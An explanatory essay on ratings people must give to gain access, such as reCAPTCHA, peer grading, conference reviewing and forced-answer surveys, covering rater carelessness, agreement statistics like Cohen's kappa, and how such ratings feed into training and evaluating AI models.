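# Ratings people must give to gain access: how reliable they are, and their use in training and overseeing AI

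## Ratings given in exchange for access, and the ways they go wrong

Many websites, courses and conferences make people judge something before giving them what they came for. In 2008, anyone opening an account on any of more than 40,000 websites had to type two distorted words shown in a picture. As von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues explain in *reCAPTCHA*, this kept out automated programs, which could not read the words and would otherwise have opened email accounts by the million to send spam. It also gave the people digitizing old books and newspapers a reading of one word that their text-recognition software had failed on. The other word was a control with a known answer, used to check the visitor. Anyone who could not make out the words could press a button for a new pair, but could not skip the test. Yong (2008), in *Using our powers for good*, reported that most of the people typing had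 no idea they were transcribing books. The two-word test is no longer used. The familiar "I am not a robot" box mostly tracks how the cursor moves toward it, according to an explainer from Harvard.

A required rating is a rating, label or review that a person must give to get something else. The typed word counts as one, since the visitor is labeling a picture with the word it shows. The gate is the point where someone withholds access until the person gives the rating.

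Law and von Ahn, in *Human Computation*, distinguish work done to gain access from work done for money, on marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and work done for fun, in games whose players label images as they go. The line between access and money is a bit blurry, because a wage is also something people get only after doing the work. But paid raters took on the rating as a job and expect someone to judge the result, while people who rate to gain access wanted something else, such as an email account or a course grade. People who volunteer a rating, say by reviewing a restaurant, are under no pressure to do so. Prompted ratings, such as when an app asks for stars but offers a "not now" button, are the easiest to confuse with required ones. If people can decline and still get what they came for, the rating is not required, however often the app asks. This matters for the data because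 people who don't feel like rating can dismiss a prompt, but when a rating is required they submit one anyway.

The online course platform edX, the machine learning conference ICML and the computer vision conference CVPR have similar requirements. So does Twitter's Birdwatch (now X's Community Notes), which lets users add context to misleading posts.

| Setting | Behind the gate | What the person must do | Can one skip? |
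| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CAPTCHA (2008) | Entry to a website | Type two distorted words | No, but a button brings a new pair |
| Peer grading (edX) | The next step of the assignment | Grade a set number of classmates' answers against a rubric | No |
| Conference reviewing (ICML 2026, CVPR 2025) | Consideration of one's own papers | Review other people's papers | Sometimes. At ICML each paper must name one reviewer, and anyone with four or more papers must serve. CVPR excused authors from other fields and those on parental leave or military service |
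| Moderation (Twitter, 2022) | The right to write notes | Rate other people's notes until one's score rises from zero to five | Only by not writing notes |
| In-app ratings | The next song, screen or chat reply | Tap a star or thumb, or pick one of two answers | It varies. With a "not now" button the request is only a prompt |

The last column changes often. ACL Rolling Review's *Author reviewing exemptions from July 2025 cycle* listed acceptable reasons for authors in computational linguistics not to review, but a later policy, which applies from October 2026, removed them. The access withheld can also be fairly minor. At ACL Rolling Review, reviewers who miss the deadline and stay silent cannot see the reviews of their own papers.

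Gates also differ in whether the ratings have to be good. On edX, the next step opens once the learner has submitted the required number of grades. Birdwatch newcomers had to identify helpful and unhelpful notes reliably before their scores rose, so rating notes at random would not have been enough. reCAPTCHA was in between, since it checked one word and accepted the other without checking it.

### Four kinds of bad rating

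Suppose learners in an online astronomy course must mark classmates' answers out of 10 before they can see their own grades. One classmate writes that winters are cold because the Earth is then farther from the Sun. This is wrong, because winter is caused by the tilt of the Earth's axis, and the Earth is nearest the Sun during the northern winter. The instructor would give the answer 2.

A careless rater answers without attending to the item, whether at random, in a fixed pattern or by leaving the default in place. For example, a rater might give a 10 after five seconds and comment "good job". Carelessness is hard to detect from a single mark, but it can show in the rest of the rater's record, as a row of identical 10s or marks that have no relation to anyone else's. Class Central's *The Problems of Peer Assessments at Scale* describes learners who score submissions without looking at them,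 because the course withholds their own score until they have scored others. Even a blank page may pass as a result. In written reviews, careless raters write text that would fit any paper, and CVPR lists short or generic text among its signs of an irresponsible review.

A learner who makes an honest mistake can give almost the same rating as a careless one. The learner reads the answer carefully, shares its misconception and gives it 9. The time spent looks normal, and the comment is about the answer ("clear explanation of the distance effect"). The same learner may rate other answers very well, because the mistake comes from a single gap in knowledge and affects only questions that depend on it. Removing this learner for carelessness would be a mistake, and the course would lose a good grader.

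A strategic rater pays attention to the item but gives the rating that benefits them. If the course ranks its learners, a rival might give the winter answer a 0, and a friend of its writer might give it a 10. Such a rater marks accurately except when they have something at stake, so finding the pattern takes information that the ratings don't contain, such as who competes with whom, who knows whom, and who marked whom last week. Class Central notes that the honor code of Coursera, another course platform, covers revenge scoring. It also reports one learner's claim that a peer gave them a low mark after they had marked down that peer's plagiarized work.

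The last failure is delegation, in which software or an AI model produces the rating and a person submits it as their own. Our astronomy grader pastes the answer into a chatbot and copies back a 2, with a paragraph about axial tilt. This is the most accurate mark of the four, so delegation does little harm if the course only needs correct marks. It is a failure if the rating was meant to get learners to read each other's work, or to provide a human check on something an AI had already judged, because no person has done the reading or checking. A single delegated rating is hard to spot, but ratings from many people may show comments in the same style, and shared mistakes where several people used the same model.

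Reviewers do this even after promising not to. ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) describes required reviewers who broke rules they had agreed to on using large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. The guidelines of WACV, another computer vision conference, class both one-sentence reviews and LLM-written reviews as highly irresponsible behavior. Treating both as misconduct makes sense, but they need different methods of detection, because a one-sentence review is conspicuously thin, while an LLM-written one may be longer and more polished than an honest reviewer's.

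These categories can overlap. For example, a strategic rater can have a chatbot write the justification for a mark chosen in advance. Careless ratings can also be accurate. If most answers in a course deserve a 10, a learner who gives everyone a 10 is right most of the time.

### Agreement, and what it leaves out

Reliability is how closely repeated or parallel ratings of the same item agree. Validity is how well ratings measure what they are meant to measure. If five classmates all believe that distance from the Sun causes the seasons, they might rate the winter answer 9, 9, 8, 9 and 9. Those ratings are very reliable but not valid, because they are about seven points too high.

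Adding more raters would not remove an error they all share. Suppose each rating is the true value plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The average of ten ratings has a standard deviation of 2/√10, or about 0.6, because the independent errors mostly cancel. An error of seven points that every rater shares stays at seven points however many raters there are. Agreement is therefore good evidence of truth only to the extent that the raters could have gone wrong separately. Their errors are not independent if they share a misconception, start from the same default setting or consult the same chatbot.

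The simplest measure of reliability is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Its weakness is that two people who nearly always click the same button will agree often without looking at anything. Cohen's kappa is the usual correction. Write pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each rater uses each answer. Then

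κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and a negative value means less.

Take two people who must each rate 400 chatbot replies as "good" or "bad", and who each click "good" 380 times:

| | B: good | B: bad | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: good | 362 | 18 | 380 |
| A: bad | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 380 | 20 | 400 |

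A and B agree on 364 of the 400 replies, so pₒ = 0.91, but chance alone would produce nearly as much agreement. Two people who each click "good" 95% of the time, regardless of the reply, would agree on "good" with probability 0.95 × 0.95 and on "bad" with probability 0.05 × 0.05, so pₑ = 0.905. Kappa is then (0.91 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.05. Of the 20 replies that A called bad, B called only two bad, and the expected number by chance is one.

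For contrast, *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, or 85%, which is less than the two clickers. But one obstetrician calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so chance agreement is only 0.52 and kappa is 0.69.

Kappa depends on how "chance" is defined, and Vanbelle and colleagues set out several definitions. If chance means that both raters toss a fair coin, the formula reduces to 2pₒ − 1, and the two clickers score 0.82 instead of 0.05 for the same ratings. If both had clicked "good" every time, Cohen's kappa would be undefined, because pₑ would be 1 and the formula would divide zero by zero. A simpler measure to report alongside kappa is agreement computed separately for each answer. For the clickers, it is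 95% on "good" and 10% on "bad", and the 10% matters more when the ratings are meant to find bad replies.

A low kappa also doesn't prove that anyone was careless. Two people tapping "bad" at random about once in 20 replies could produce the same table, but so could two attentive people. Suppose only two of the 400 replies were really bad, and both raters caught both, but each also misjudged a different 18 good ones. Each would have been right on 382 replies, or 95.5%, and kappa would still be 0.05. Vanbelle and colleagues connect this to statisticians' narrower sense of reliability, which is how well ratings tell items apart within a particular population. When nearly all the items are alike, even small errors outweigh the real differences between them.

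### Where AI developers use human ratings

Developers use human ratings as training labels, as preference data, for evaluation and to flag bad outputs. Training labels are marks people put on examples, such as which posts are spam, and a model learns to reproduce them. Preference data are judgments about which of several outputs is better. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how these judgments shape a language model in reinforcement learning with human feedback (RLHF). Annotators rank outputs, and where several people ranked the same outputs, the developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. They use the result to build a reward model, which can score any new output, and then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. In the most common version, the reward model's scores r(A) and r(B) for two outputs are fitted so that the probability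 of a person preferring A is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores mean an even split, and a lead of about 1.1 means that three people in four prefer A. A related method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In evaluation, people rate a model's outputs to measure how good the model is. In flagging, they mark individual outputs as harmful or wrong so that someone can look into them. The damage done by bad ratings depends on how the ratings are used. In training they become label noise, errors in the data from which a model learns, while a missed flag may leave a bad output in place.

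Developers can check annotators' labels against "gold" labels that the developers wrote themselves, or against other annotators' labels. Coyne argues that neither check suits every purpose. If annotators stand in for developers who lack the time to judge every case, the developers' own labels are the right standard. If annotators report on some fact, their agreement is evidence that they are tracking it. But if they are meant to represent the views of a population, there may be no reason to expect them to agree. A 60–40 split over which of two replies is better can then be the correct result, in which case a low kappa is not a defect.

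Careless raters are harder to find in preference data than in transcription, because a person with unusual tastes and a person tapping at random both disagree with the majority. Showing the same pair of replies twice, with the positions swapped, partly solves this. A rater with a real preference will tend to choose the same reply both times, while one who habitually taps the left-hand button will tend to switch replies.

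## What being required to answer does to the answers

Requiring a rating changes who answers and can change how much effort they make. People who volunteer ratings often differ from people who don't. They may have liked the course more, or they may have a complaint. An average of only their ratings then suffers from selection bias, which the requirement can reduce by bringing in people who would have stayed silent. But those people least wanted to answer, so they may rush, and the requirement may annoy people who would have answered willingly.

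Suppose 100 students can rate a course from 1 to 5. Sixty would do it voluntarily, and their ratings would average 4.0. The other 40 think less of the course and would average 3.0 if they answered carefully. The true average for the class is 3.6, so a voluntary survey comes out 0.4 too high. If the course requires a rating and everyone answers carefully, the average is 3.6. If the reluctant 40 all click 5 to finish quickly, the average is 4.4, which is twice as far off as the voluntary survey. If they click at random, their ratings average about 3 and the course gets about 3.6 again, even though 40 of the 100 ratings are meaningless. So requiring ratings can make an average more or less accurate, and an accurate average doesn't show that everyone answered carefully.

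A gate also brings in reluctant people only if they can't easily leave. Medical students can't give up their grades, but someone filling in an online questionnaire can close the window, and a reader who must answer a question to see a news article can read something else. If many people leave, the ratings come from those willing to put up with the gate, which is another kind of selection.

### A medical school that held back grades

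Third-year medical students at the Lebanese American University rotate through seven clerkships, periods of clinical training in fields such as surgery and pediatrics. After each clerkship, the school asks them to fill in an anonymous form, rating 13 statements about it on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". In 2014–15 the form was optional. The school sent 343 invitations to a class of 49 students over the year and got 192 forms back, or 56%. From the following year, it released grades only to students who had filled in the form. Over six months it sent 171 invitations to the next class, also of 49 students, and got 171 forms back.

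The ratings hardly changed when they were required. The school's researchers found a significant difference for only one clerkship, obstetrics and gynecology, which averaged 56.6 out of 65 from volunteers and 50.3 from students who had to answer. They compared several clerkships, so one difference of that size could be due to chance. Students added written comments about as often in both years.

One possible reason is that there was little selection bias to remove. In the voluntary year, students who filled in the forms had similar ages and grades to those who didn't. Women were overrepresented in two clerkships (in primary care they made up 53% of those who answered and 21% of those who didn't), and largely the same students answered each time. But the comparison is between two different classes, so a difference between them could also have hidden an effect of the requirement.

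The reliability of the ratings was high in both years, at about 0.94 for all the forms together. This figure is Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely one person's answers to the different statements go together. It is not a measure of agreement between raters. For a form with k statements,

α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the variances of the statements / variance of the total score)

If every student ticked a single column all the way down, and they didn't all choose the same column, alpha would be exactly 1. Random clicking lowers alpha, but ticking one column raises it, so a high alpha is weak evidence that students read the statements.

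The researchers therefore tested whether students were paying attention. In December 2015 they added a sham item to the middle of the required form, stating that the clerkship had helped with the student's application to the bank. Of the 43 students who filled in the form (six others were on vacation), 14 agreed or strongly agreed. The researchers then asked the whole class about their answers to the item in an anonymous paper survey, and concluded that about a third had answered without paying attention. Students who had noticed the item thought it was a technical error.

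The number of careless students could be quite different from 14. Someone clicking at random on a five-point scale has a 2 in 5 chance of choosing "agree" or "strongly agree", so if all the careless students clicked at random, 14 agreeing would suggest that about 35 of the 43 were careless. If the careless students all ticked "agree" for every item, there were just 14. Students who ticked the middle column throughout would not have been detected. A few attentive students may also have agreed as a joke, which would make the true number lower. With a sample of only 43, even the share who agreed with the sham item, 33%, has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 48%.

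It is also unclear whether the requirement caused any of this, because no voluntary group saw the sham item, and volunteers rush through forms too. If the second class was like the first, about 19 of the 43 would not have volunteered, so the reluctant students could account for all 14. But the 14 could equally include willing students who had grown tired of the same form after every clerkship. To find out, the school would have had to assign students at random to a voluntary or a required form, with the sham item on both.

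The 14 students gave slightly lower ratings than the others, but the difference was not significant. However, careless answers can leave the overall average intact while hiding the differences between clerkships, which matter more to a school that wants to know which clerkship needs fixing. If a third of the forms have nothing to do with the clerkship they are about, a real gap of 6 points between two clerkships will show up as a gap of about 4.

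### Surveys that don't allow blanks

Survey researchers have run the randomized comparison that the medical school didn't. To avoid missing data, many online questionnaires use forced answering, a setting that keeps the next page from loading until the respondent has answered every question on the current one. This withholds much less than the medical school did, since respondents only get the next page for answering and are free to leave.

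For *Implementation of the forced answering option within online surveys* (2015), Décieux, Mergener and colleagues emailed a survey of around 100 questions about relationships and sexuality to about 20,000 students at two German universities. They randomly assigned the 625 students in the sample to three groups. The first group could leave any question blank. The second got an error page if they tried to. The third also had to answer every question, but could choose "prefer not to answer". Nobody knew the rule in advance, so students in the second group only discovered it when they tried to skip a question.

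| | Free to skip (219) | Must answer (205) | Must answer, with "prefer not to answer" (201) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left before the end | 13.7% | 14.1% | 9.0% |
| Tried to skip a question | 36.1% | 39.0% | 16.9% |
| Failed attention checks | 12.5% | 9.5% | 11.6% |
| Admitted dishonest answers | 20.7% | 24.3% | 13.0% |
| Questions left unanswered, per person | 1.3 | 0 | 1.7 |

Forced answering made almost no difference to how many people left, though with about 200 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect of a few percentage points.

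Décieux and colleagues then regrouped the students by whether they had seen the error page. Of the 80 students in the second group who tried to skip a question and saw the page, 35% left before the end. The comparison group combined the students who were free to skip with those in the second group who never tried, and 9% of them left. The researchers conclude that forcing people to answer drives them away.

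But that comparison is no longer randomized. People who try to skip a question might have left anyway, because they may already be losing patience or find the topic embarrassing. The percentages imply that 28 of the 29 students who left the second group were among the 80 who had tried to skip. In the group that was free to skip, about 79 students skipped something and 30 left, but Décieux and colleagues don't report how many did both. If all 30 had skipped a question first, then 38% of the skippers left without being forced to answer, and the error page made no difference.

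The points at which people gave up suggest that forced answering may well have driven some of them out, though we can't tell from the 35% how many. Among the 80, departures jumped at a question about what they would like to change in their partner, which they had to answer in their own words, and again near the end, at a question about their experience of venereal disease. People who had come that far were probably leaving because of the question itself.

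The requirement didn't seem to make people less attentive. Failure rates on the attention checks, which told respondents to tick a particular answer, did not differ significantly between the groups. This may be due to the topic, as 81% said they found the survey interesting or very interesting. Few course or conference rating forms would interest as many people.

Honesty did differ between the groups. At the end, the researchers asked how many questions people had not answered honestly. The share admitting to at least one was lowest, at 13%, in the group that could choose "prefer not to answer", compared with 24% among those who had to give a real answer and 21% among those who could leave questions blank. Nobody had told this last group that they could skip questions, and most of them never did. A visible way to decline seems to have mattered more than the absence of a rule. Few answers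 were lost, since people left fewer than two questions out of about 100 unanswered. The figures leave out everyone who quit before the honesty question, and they depend on people truthfully reporting their own dishonesty.

An earlier study, Stieger, Reips and Voracek's *Forced‐response in online surveys* (2007), found a much larger effect on dropout. It used a questionnaire on the student server of the University of Vienna. According to Décieux and colleagues, 64.1% of the people forced to answer dropped out, against 18.6% of the others. Forcing also changed the mix of people who stayed, because men and women dropped out at different rates only when they could skip questions. But this was a quasi-experiment, which lacks full random assignment, so some of the gap may come from differences between the people in the two groups.

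### Anger as an explanation

Stieger and colleagues explain their result by reactance, which the psychologist Jack Brehm described in 1966. When something threatens a freedom people thought they had, they become motivated to restore it. Requiring answers in a survey takes away the freedom to leave a question blank, and the obvious way to get it back is to quit. People who stay may give false answers, or put in just enough effort to reach the next page, which survey researchers call satisficing.

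The German team tested this in a later experiment with 914 students, again on relationships and sexuality. This time they told students at the start whether they had to answer every question or could skip some. Sischka (2017), in *The influence of Forced Answering on response behavior in Online Surveys*, reports a hazard ratio of 1.47 for dropout. At any point in the questionnaire, students still taking part were about 47% more likely to leave if they had to answer every question than if they could skip. The 95% confidence interval is 1.02 to 2.11, so the effect could be anywhere from trivial to about a doubling.

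Among the people who stayed, answers to an open-ended question averaged 54 characters in the forced group and 74 in the other. Meaningless answers were rare in both groups, but made up 3.6% of answers in the forced group and 0.8% in the other. Some of this is probably selection, because people with nothing to say could skip the question in one group but had to type something in the other. Even so, requiring an answer replaces blanks with short or meaningless answers, which are harder to recognize.

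The evidence for reactance as the cause is thinner. Décieux, Mergener and colleagues (2017), in *Getting to the Bottom of Response Behavior When Using Forced Answering*, measured it with four statements, such as that the questionnaire had made the person angry, each rated from 1 to 5. Students weren't very angry in either group. The overall average was 1.77, and forced answering raised it by 0.10. They calculate that this extra anger increased the odds of leaving by 13%. But they asked about anger only after people had finished or pressed a button to leave, and someone who has just quit a questionnaire may well call it annoying to justify quitting. The researchers list this order of events as a limitation.

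They also list more faking among the effects of forced answering, but their numbers don't really support this. About a quarter of the students admitted to some dishonest answers, and the odds were practically the same in both groups (an odds ratio of 1.03). The claim relies on a 4% increase in the odds through reactance, which did not show up in the total effect. The abstract of the published article, *The Impact of Forced Answering and Reactance on Answering Behavior* (Sischka, Décieux and colleagues, 2020), lists more reactance, more dropout and shorter open-ended answers as direct effects, but not faking.

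Other experiments found that forced answering had no effect on dropout. Décieux and colleagues point out in their 2015 paper that several of these used commercial panels, whose members collect points or other rewards for finishing surveys. That situation is closer to a required rating, because people who leave lose something. Annoyed people then tend to stay, and any effect of their annoyance shows up in their answers. So when a course gets 100% of its forms back, that doesn't show that its students didn't mind filling them in.

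### Questions in front of an article

From 2012 to 2022, Google ran what was in effect a large experiment on gates that people can easily walk away from. When readers opened an article on a participating site, a survey question covered part of it until they answered. Google (2018) calls this a surveywall, by analogy with a paywall. Market researchers paid Google for the answers, and Google paid the publisher. By 2018 the network had more than 1,500 sites, mostly news sites. Google stopped serving new surveys on publishers' sites on December 1, 2022.

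The surveywall could have ended up much closer to reCAPTCHA. Henning (2012) writes in *In search of an answer* that Google mainly wanted to help publishers earn money, and first tried having readers do small tasks like those on Mechanical Turk. Readers preferred surveys to these tasks by a factor of three or four.

It is unclear whether the surveywall required an answer. Google's *Overview for publishers* says that users could complete a survey to view the content or choose to skip it, and Google's 2018 paper mentions skipping and paying for a subscription as alternatives. *How Representative are Google Consumer Surveys?* (Tanenbaum, Krishnamurty and Stern) describes an X that removed the question from the screen. The Pew Research Center (2012) gives a stricter list of alternatives: asking for a different question, doing something else such as logging in or sharing the article, or giving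 up on reading it. The rules may have differed between sites and years. Where clicking the X opened the article, the people who answered did so by choice. Surveywall data therefore mix required and optional answers in unknown proportions.

Most readers who met Google's surveywall didn't answer. Google gives a response rate of 25%, counting anyone who saw a survey and answered at least its first question. Santoso, Stein and Stevenson, in *Survey Experiments with Google Consumer Surveys*, found that 70–75% of readers did not respond to their one-question surveys, and 94% refused or gave up partway through a ten-question survey. They cite 66% as the typical nonresponse for web surveys, so the surveywall had a lower response rate than an ordinary web survey. The medical school, which withheld students' grades until they responded, got everyone to answer 13 questions.

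Even so, the results were fairly close to those of other surveys. The Pew Research Center compared answers to 48 questions with those from its own telephone surveys and found a median difference of 3 percentage points. The mean difference was 6, because the results for a few questions differed widely. For example, 71% of internet users told Pew's interviewers that they looked up health information online, but only 52% said so on the surveywall.

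When a surveywall and a telephone survey differ, the surveywall may be more accurate. In the telephone survey, 58% of internet users said they talked with their neighbors at least weekly, and 34% said they had contacted a public official in the past year. On the surveywall, the figures were 43% and 18%, which were closer to the government's own survey. Pew notes that surveys with low response rates tend to overstate how engaged the public is, because people who agree to a long interview are often the kind who also volunteer and write to officials. Surveywall respondents were trying to read an article and hadn't agreed to a long interview, which may be why the surveywall had less of this bias.

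*Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Surveys* (Sostek, 2019), Google's own test, measured the surveywall against benchmarks on 21 questions and compared its error with that of three commercial panels Pew had studied. After weighting to match the population, the average error was 8.7 points for the surveywall and 8.3 for the panels. Both had too many politically and civically engaged people. The surveywall also had too many college graduates, perhaps because most of the answers came from news sites. In an independent test of a single question, Tanenbaum and colleagues found that 46% of surveywall respondents lived in households that relied mostly or entirely on cell phones, against 52% in a government survey.

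On selection, the surveywall was about as good as a panel of paid volunteers. But nearly all the benchmark questions were about the respondents themselves, such as whether they owned their home or had voted. People already know these things and can answer correctly in a couple of seconds. Rating someone else's essay requires reading it first, so good results on the benchmark questions don't show that ratings would be good.

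### How hard the readers tried

*Online Microsurveys for User Experience Research* (Huffaker, Kossinets and colleagues, 2014), a study by Google and Cornell researchers, found that people most often answered a surveywall question in four seconds, and took just under ten on average. The researchers also gave each reader one of several trap questions. When asked for the color of a red ball, 90% answered correctly, though some of them may have picked "red" by luck. When the question explained that it was testing attention and told readers to mark "Very Often", 73% did so, compared with 97% on a similar paper survey. Only 57% passed a trap that told them to ignore the question about a basketball's color and pick "blue".

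Some of those failures must come from the wording, since the last trap question is harder to follow than the first. The paper survey had different respondents, so comparing against its 97% doesn't isolate the effect of the gate. But the results suggest that readers took in little beyond the start of a question.

When readers had to type an answer, an average of 7.8% of answers across 25 questions were garbage such as "blah" or "who cares". The rate for individual questions ranged from 1.8% to 23.4%. It tended to be higher on questions where more people wrote "I don't know", and Huffaker and colleagues take this to mean that people typed nonsense when they weren't sure what the question was asking. If they are right, unclear questions cause some of the answers that look careless.

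Google's 2018 paper acknowledges that readers may simply want to see the article. It says that Google filtered out gibberish and could stop showing surveys to people who were chronically inattentive. The paper contrasts survey-takers who want to read an article with users of Google's phone app, who earned between 10 cents and a dollar of store credit per survey. The app users' motive for answering badly was to complete as many surveys as possible.

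Santoso and colleagues measured how inattention affected results by repeating four well-known experiments on the surveywall. Each experiment depends on people noticing how a question is worded. In one, many more Americans say that the government spends too little when the question mentions "assistance to the poor" than when it mentions "welfare". The gap was 35–40 points in face-to-face interviews from the 1980s and 23–24 points on the surveywall. Gaps in other online samples have ranged from 15 to 38 points, so the smaller gap on the surveywall is not strong evidence of inattention on its own.

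Effects shrank most clearly in the most complicated task, in which people choose between two programs against a deadly disease, one with a certain outcome and one that is a gamble. People favor the certain option when the question counts lives saved, and avoid it when the same outcomes are described as lives lost. Earlier studies found gaps of 32 to 60 points between the two versions, but on the surveywall the gap was 25 points. In two simpler experiments, which asked people only how many items on a list they opposed, the effects were within five points of the earlier ones.

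All four effects still pointed in the expected direction. Between 25% and 42% of those who answered chose "don't know", compared with about 8% in a typical web survey. Researchers can at least see these answers and set them aside. To find people who had instead picked a real answer without reading, Santoso and colleagues followed the welfare question in their ten-question survey with one asking what it had been about. About three-quarters of respondents knew. Among them, the gap between the two wordings was 28 points, compared with 24 for everyone and 12 for those who got it wrong. Excluding those who got it wrong widened the gap by four points, leaving it well below the 35–40 points found in face-to-face interviews.

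## Checking people against known answers: reCAPTCHA

The researchers who repeated the welfare experiment on Google's surveywall had to add a second question to find out who had read the first. reCAPTCHA had a check built into every task. Each visitor typed two words, one of which was a test item, an item included to check the rater because its right answer is already known. reCAPTCHA's inventors published both its rules and an accuracy test, so we can work out fairly exactly how a known answer affects the quality of required labels.

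### Two words and a vote

Two text-recognition programs first read each scanned page separately. If they disagreed about a word, or read it as something that wasn't in an English dictionary, the word counted as suspicious. Only suspicious words went to people. Von Ahn and colleagues found that at least one program had misread about 96% of the suspicious words, while both programs had read 99.74% of the others correctly.

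The suspicious word and the control word appeared in random order, with extra distortion on both. If a visitor typed the control word correctly, reCAPTCHA recorded their answer for the suspicious word as a plausible guess.

These guesses then counted as votes. A person's reading was worth one point and a program's half a point, and a reading was accepted once it reached 2.5 points. Suppose the word is "morning", and the two programs read it as "morning" and "moming". The correct reading starts with half a point, so it needs two people to type "morning". If both programs misread the word, the correct reading needs three people. The programs could add at most one point to a reading, so every accepted reading needed at least two people.

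If people disagreed, reCAPTCHA showed the word to more of them. Two answers were enough for 68% of words, and another 18% needed three. If six people asked for a new pair of words before any reading was accepted, reCAPTCHA dropped the word as unreadable. In its first year, people solved 1.2 billion of these puzzles and deciphered 440 million words, or about 2.7 puzzles per word.

A deciphered word became a control word if the first three people all gave the same answer and neither program had read the word that way. Two people agreeing with a program was enough to transcribe a word, but not to make it a control word, because control words also had to keep out software. The supply of control words therefore grew without anyone having to write them, and came to include more than 100,000 different words. reCAPTCHA showed common and rare words equally often, so a program that always guessed "today"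 would get in about once in 100,000 tries.

This arrangement can turn a shared mistake into the known answer. People saw each word without the sentence around it, so three of them might read a faded "modern" as "modem". If neither program had made the same mistake, "modem" would become the known answer, and reCAPTCHA would turn away later visitors who read the word correctly.

Von Ahn and colleagues considered whether someone could do this on purpose, by flooding the system with false answers. Software guessing at random would have to get three different control words right, and they calculated the chance of that as 1 in 10¹⁵. But people can read the control words. Suppose 1% of visitors could tell which word was the unknown one and agreed to type the same wrong word for it. They would supply all three of the first answers for one word in a million. At the 2008 rate of 4 million words a day,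 this would create about four false control words a day. If 10% of visitors took part, it would create about 4,000.

### The accuracy test

To measure accuracy, von Ahn and colleagues took 50 articles from the *New York Times* archive, chosen at random from five years between 1860 and 1970. Two professionals transcribed them by hand. The articles contained 24,080 words, and a word counted as wrong if even one letter was wrong. reCAPTCHA made 216 errors (99.1% accuracy), while one of the text-recognition programs alone made 3,976 (83.5%).

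The professionals' transcripts originally contained 189 errors. The researchers found these by checking every word where a transcript differed from reCAPTCHA, then corrected them. This check would have missed any word that both got wrong in the same way, so the true error rates could be slightly higher. The difference between reCAPTCHA's 216 errors and the professionals' 189 is small enough to be chance.

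The 99.1% is for whole articles, and people never saw most of the words in them. In books, about a quarter of words were suspicious. If that also holds for the newspaper, people read about 6,000 of the 24,080 words and software read the other 18,000. At 99.74% accuracy, the software would have made about 47 errors. That leaves about 170 errors in the 6,000 words people read, so roughly 97% of those words came out right. This estimate of human accuracy is probably too low, because the most common cause of error was software that split the page up wrongly or missed words, but it also includes the effect of a final step that corrected predictable human mistakes.

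Comparing reCAPTCHA with software and paid professionals shows that required labels can be very accurate, but it doesn't show whether volunteers would have done better or worse.

### What the control word adds

The published test measured the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the control word contributed. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people each type two words. 900 of the people are attentive and get each word right 95% of the time. The other 100 are careless and get each word right 5% of the time.

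Without a control word, 855 attentive people and 5 careless ones get the unknown word right, so 86% of the answers are correct. With a control word, reCAPTCHA keeps only the answers of people who get that word right, which is again 855 attentive people and 5 careless ones. About 812 of these 860 people, or 94%, also get the unknown word right.

No control word could raise the share of correct guesses among those that pass it above 95%, because attentive people are wrong 5% of the time. Comparing votes can catch most of those errors. If each guess that passes the control word has a 5.5% chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the first two guesses are both wrong for only 0.3% of words. Even then, they count as agreement only if both people made the same mistake.

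The control word also rejects 140 people. About a third of them (45) were attentive raters wrongly marked as careless, or false flags. A false flag did little harm on reCAPTCHA because the person just got another pair of words, but it would do much more harm if the penalty were a lost grade.

False flags are also more common for some people and words than for others. In the real system, pass rates ranged from 97.1% to 97.4% across English-speaking countries and from 92.6% to 96.9% across other countries. People passed 93.7% of the time when the control word had four letters and 96.7% when it had seven, probably because longer words give more clues.

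Now suppose the 100 careless people can tell which word is the control. They type it as accurately as anyone else and type junk for the unknown word, which is still right 5% of the time. Then 950 people pass, and 817 of their answers for the unknown word are right. That is 86%, the same as with no check. The operator would also get the wrong impression, because the pass rate rises from 86% to 95%.

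A test item therefore works only as long as people can't tell it apart from the real work. reCAPTCHA's designers took both words from old print, chose ones that software had failed to read, and showed them in random order. Still, some people remember being able to tell which was which. In the 2023 Slashdot discussion *Are CAPTCHAs More Than Just Annoying?*, one commenter recalled that only one word was easy to read, and that typing it was enough. Another recalled an imageboard, a type of anonymous forum, that urged its users to type gibberish for the second word. These are anonymous recollections, and nobody in the discussion estimated how often this happened. Gibberish would mostly have wasted time, because two people's gibberish rarely matches and so doesn't win the vote. It would have been worse if everyone had typed the same wrong word, because that word could have won.

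The pass rates suggest that few people typed at random. Of more than a billion responses, 96.1% were successful, and people who failed and tried again within 30 seconds succeeded 89.9% of the time. In the example with 100 careless people, only about a third of those who failed would pass on a second try, because most of them were careless. The actual retry rate of nearly 90% means that most failures were typos or misreadings by people who were trying. But this rate excludes people who gave up, and it can't be used to detect anyone who typed the control word correctly and junk for the other word.

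We would expect this from the way reCAPTCHA granted access. The medical school that held back grades released them whichever column students ticked, but reCAPTCHA didn't let people in for typing at random. If they couldn't tell which word was being checked, reading both was the quickest way in.

### From scanned words to traffic lights

In 2012, Google, which had bought reCAPTCHA in 2009, began to replace distorted text with pictures from Street View, its collection of street photographs. *Dazed & Confused* (Searles, Prapty and Tsudik, 2023) describes the version that followed in 2014. Visitors tick a box, software assesses their behavior, and only those who fail have to pick out the pictures that show, for example, a traffic light.

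Answers about pictures are harder to check than typed words, because each square in a grid has only two possible answers. If a grid mixed squares with known and unknown answers, as reCAPTCHA mixed words, someone clicking at random would get six known squares right once in 64 tries. The grid would need 17 known squares to make a lucky pass as rare as it was with words, but a four-by-four grid has only 16 squares. Agreement is also weaker evidence that an answer is right, because three people clicking at random give the same answer for a square a quarter of the time, while three people typing random words almost never agree.

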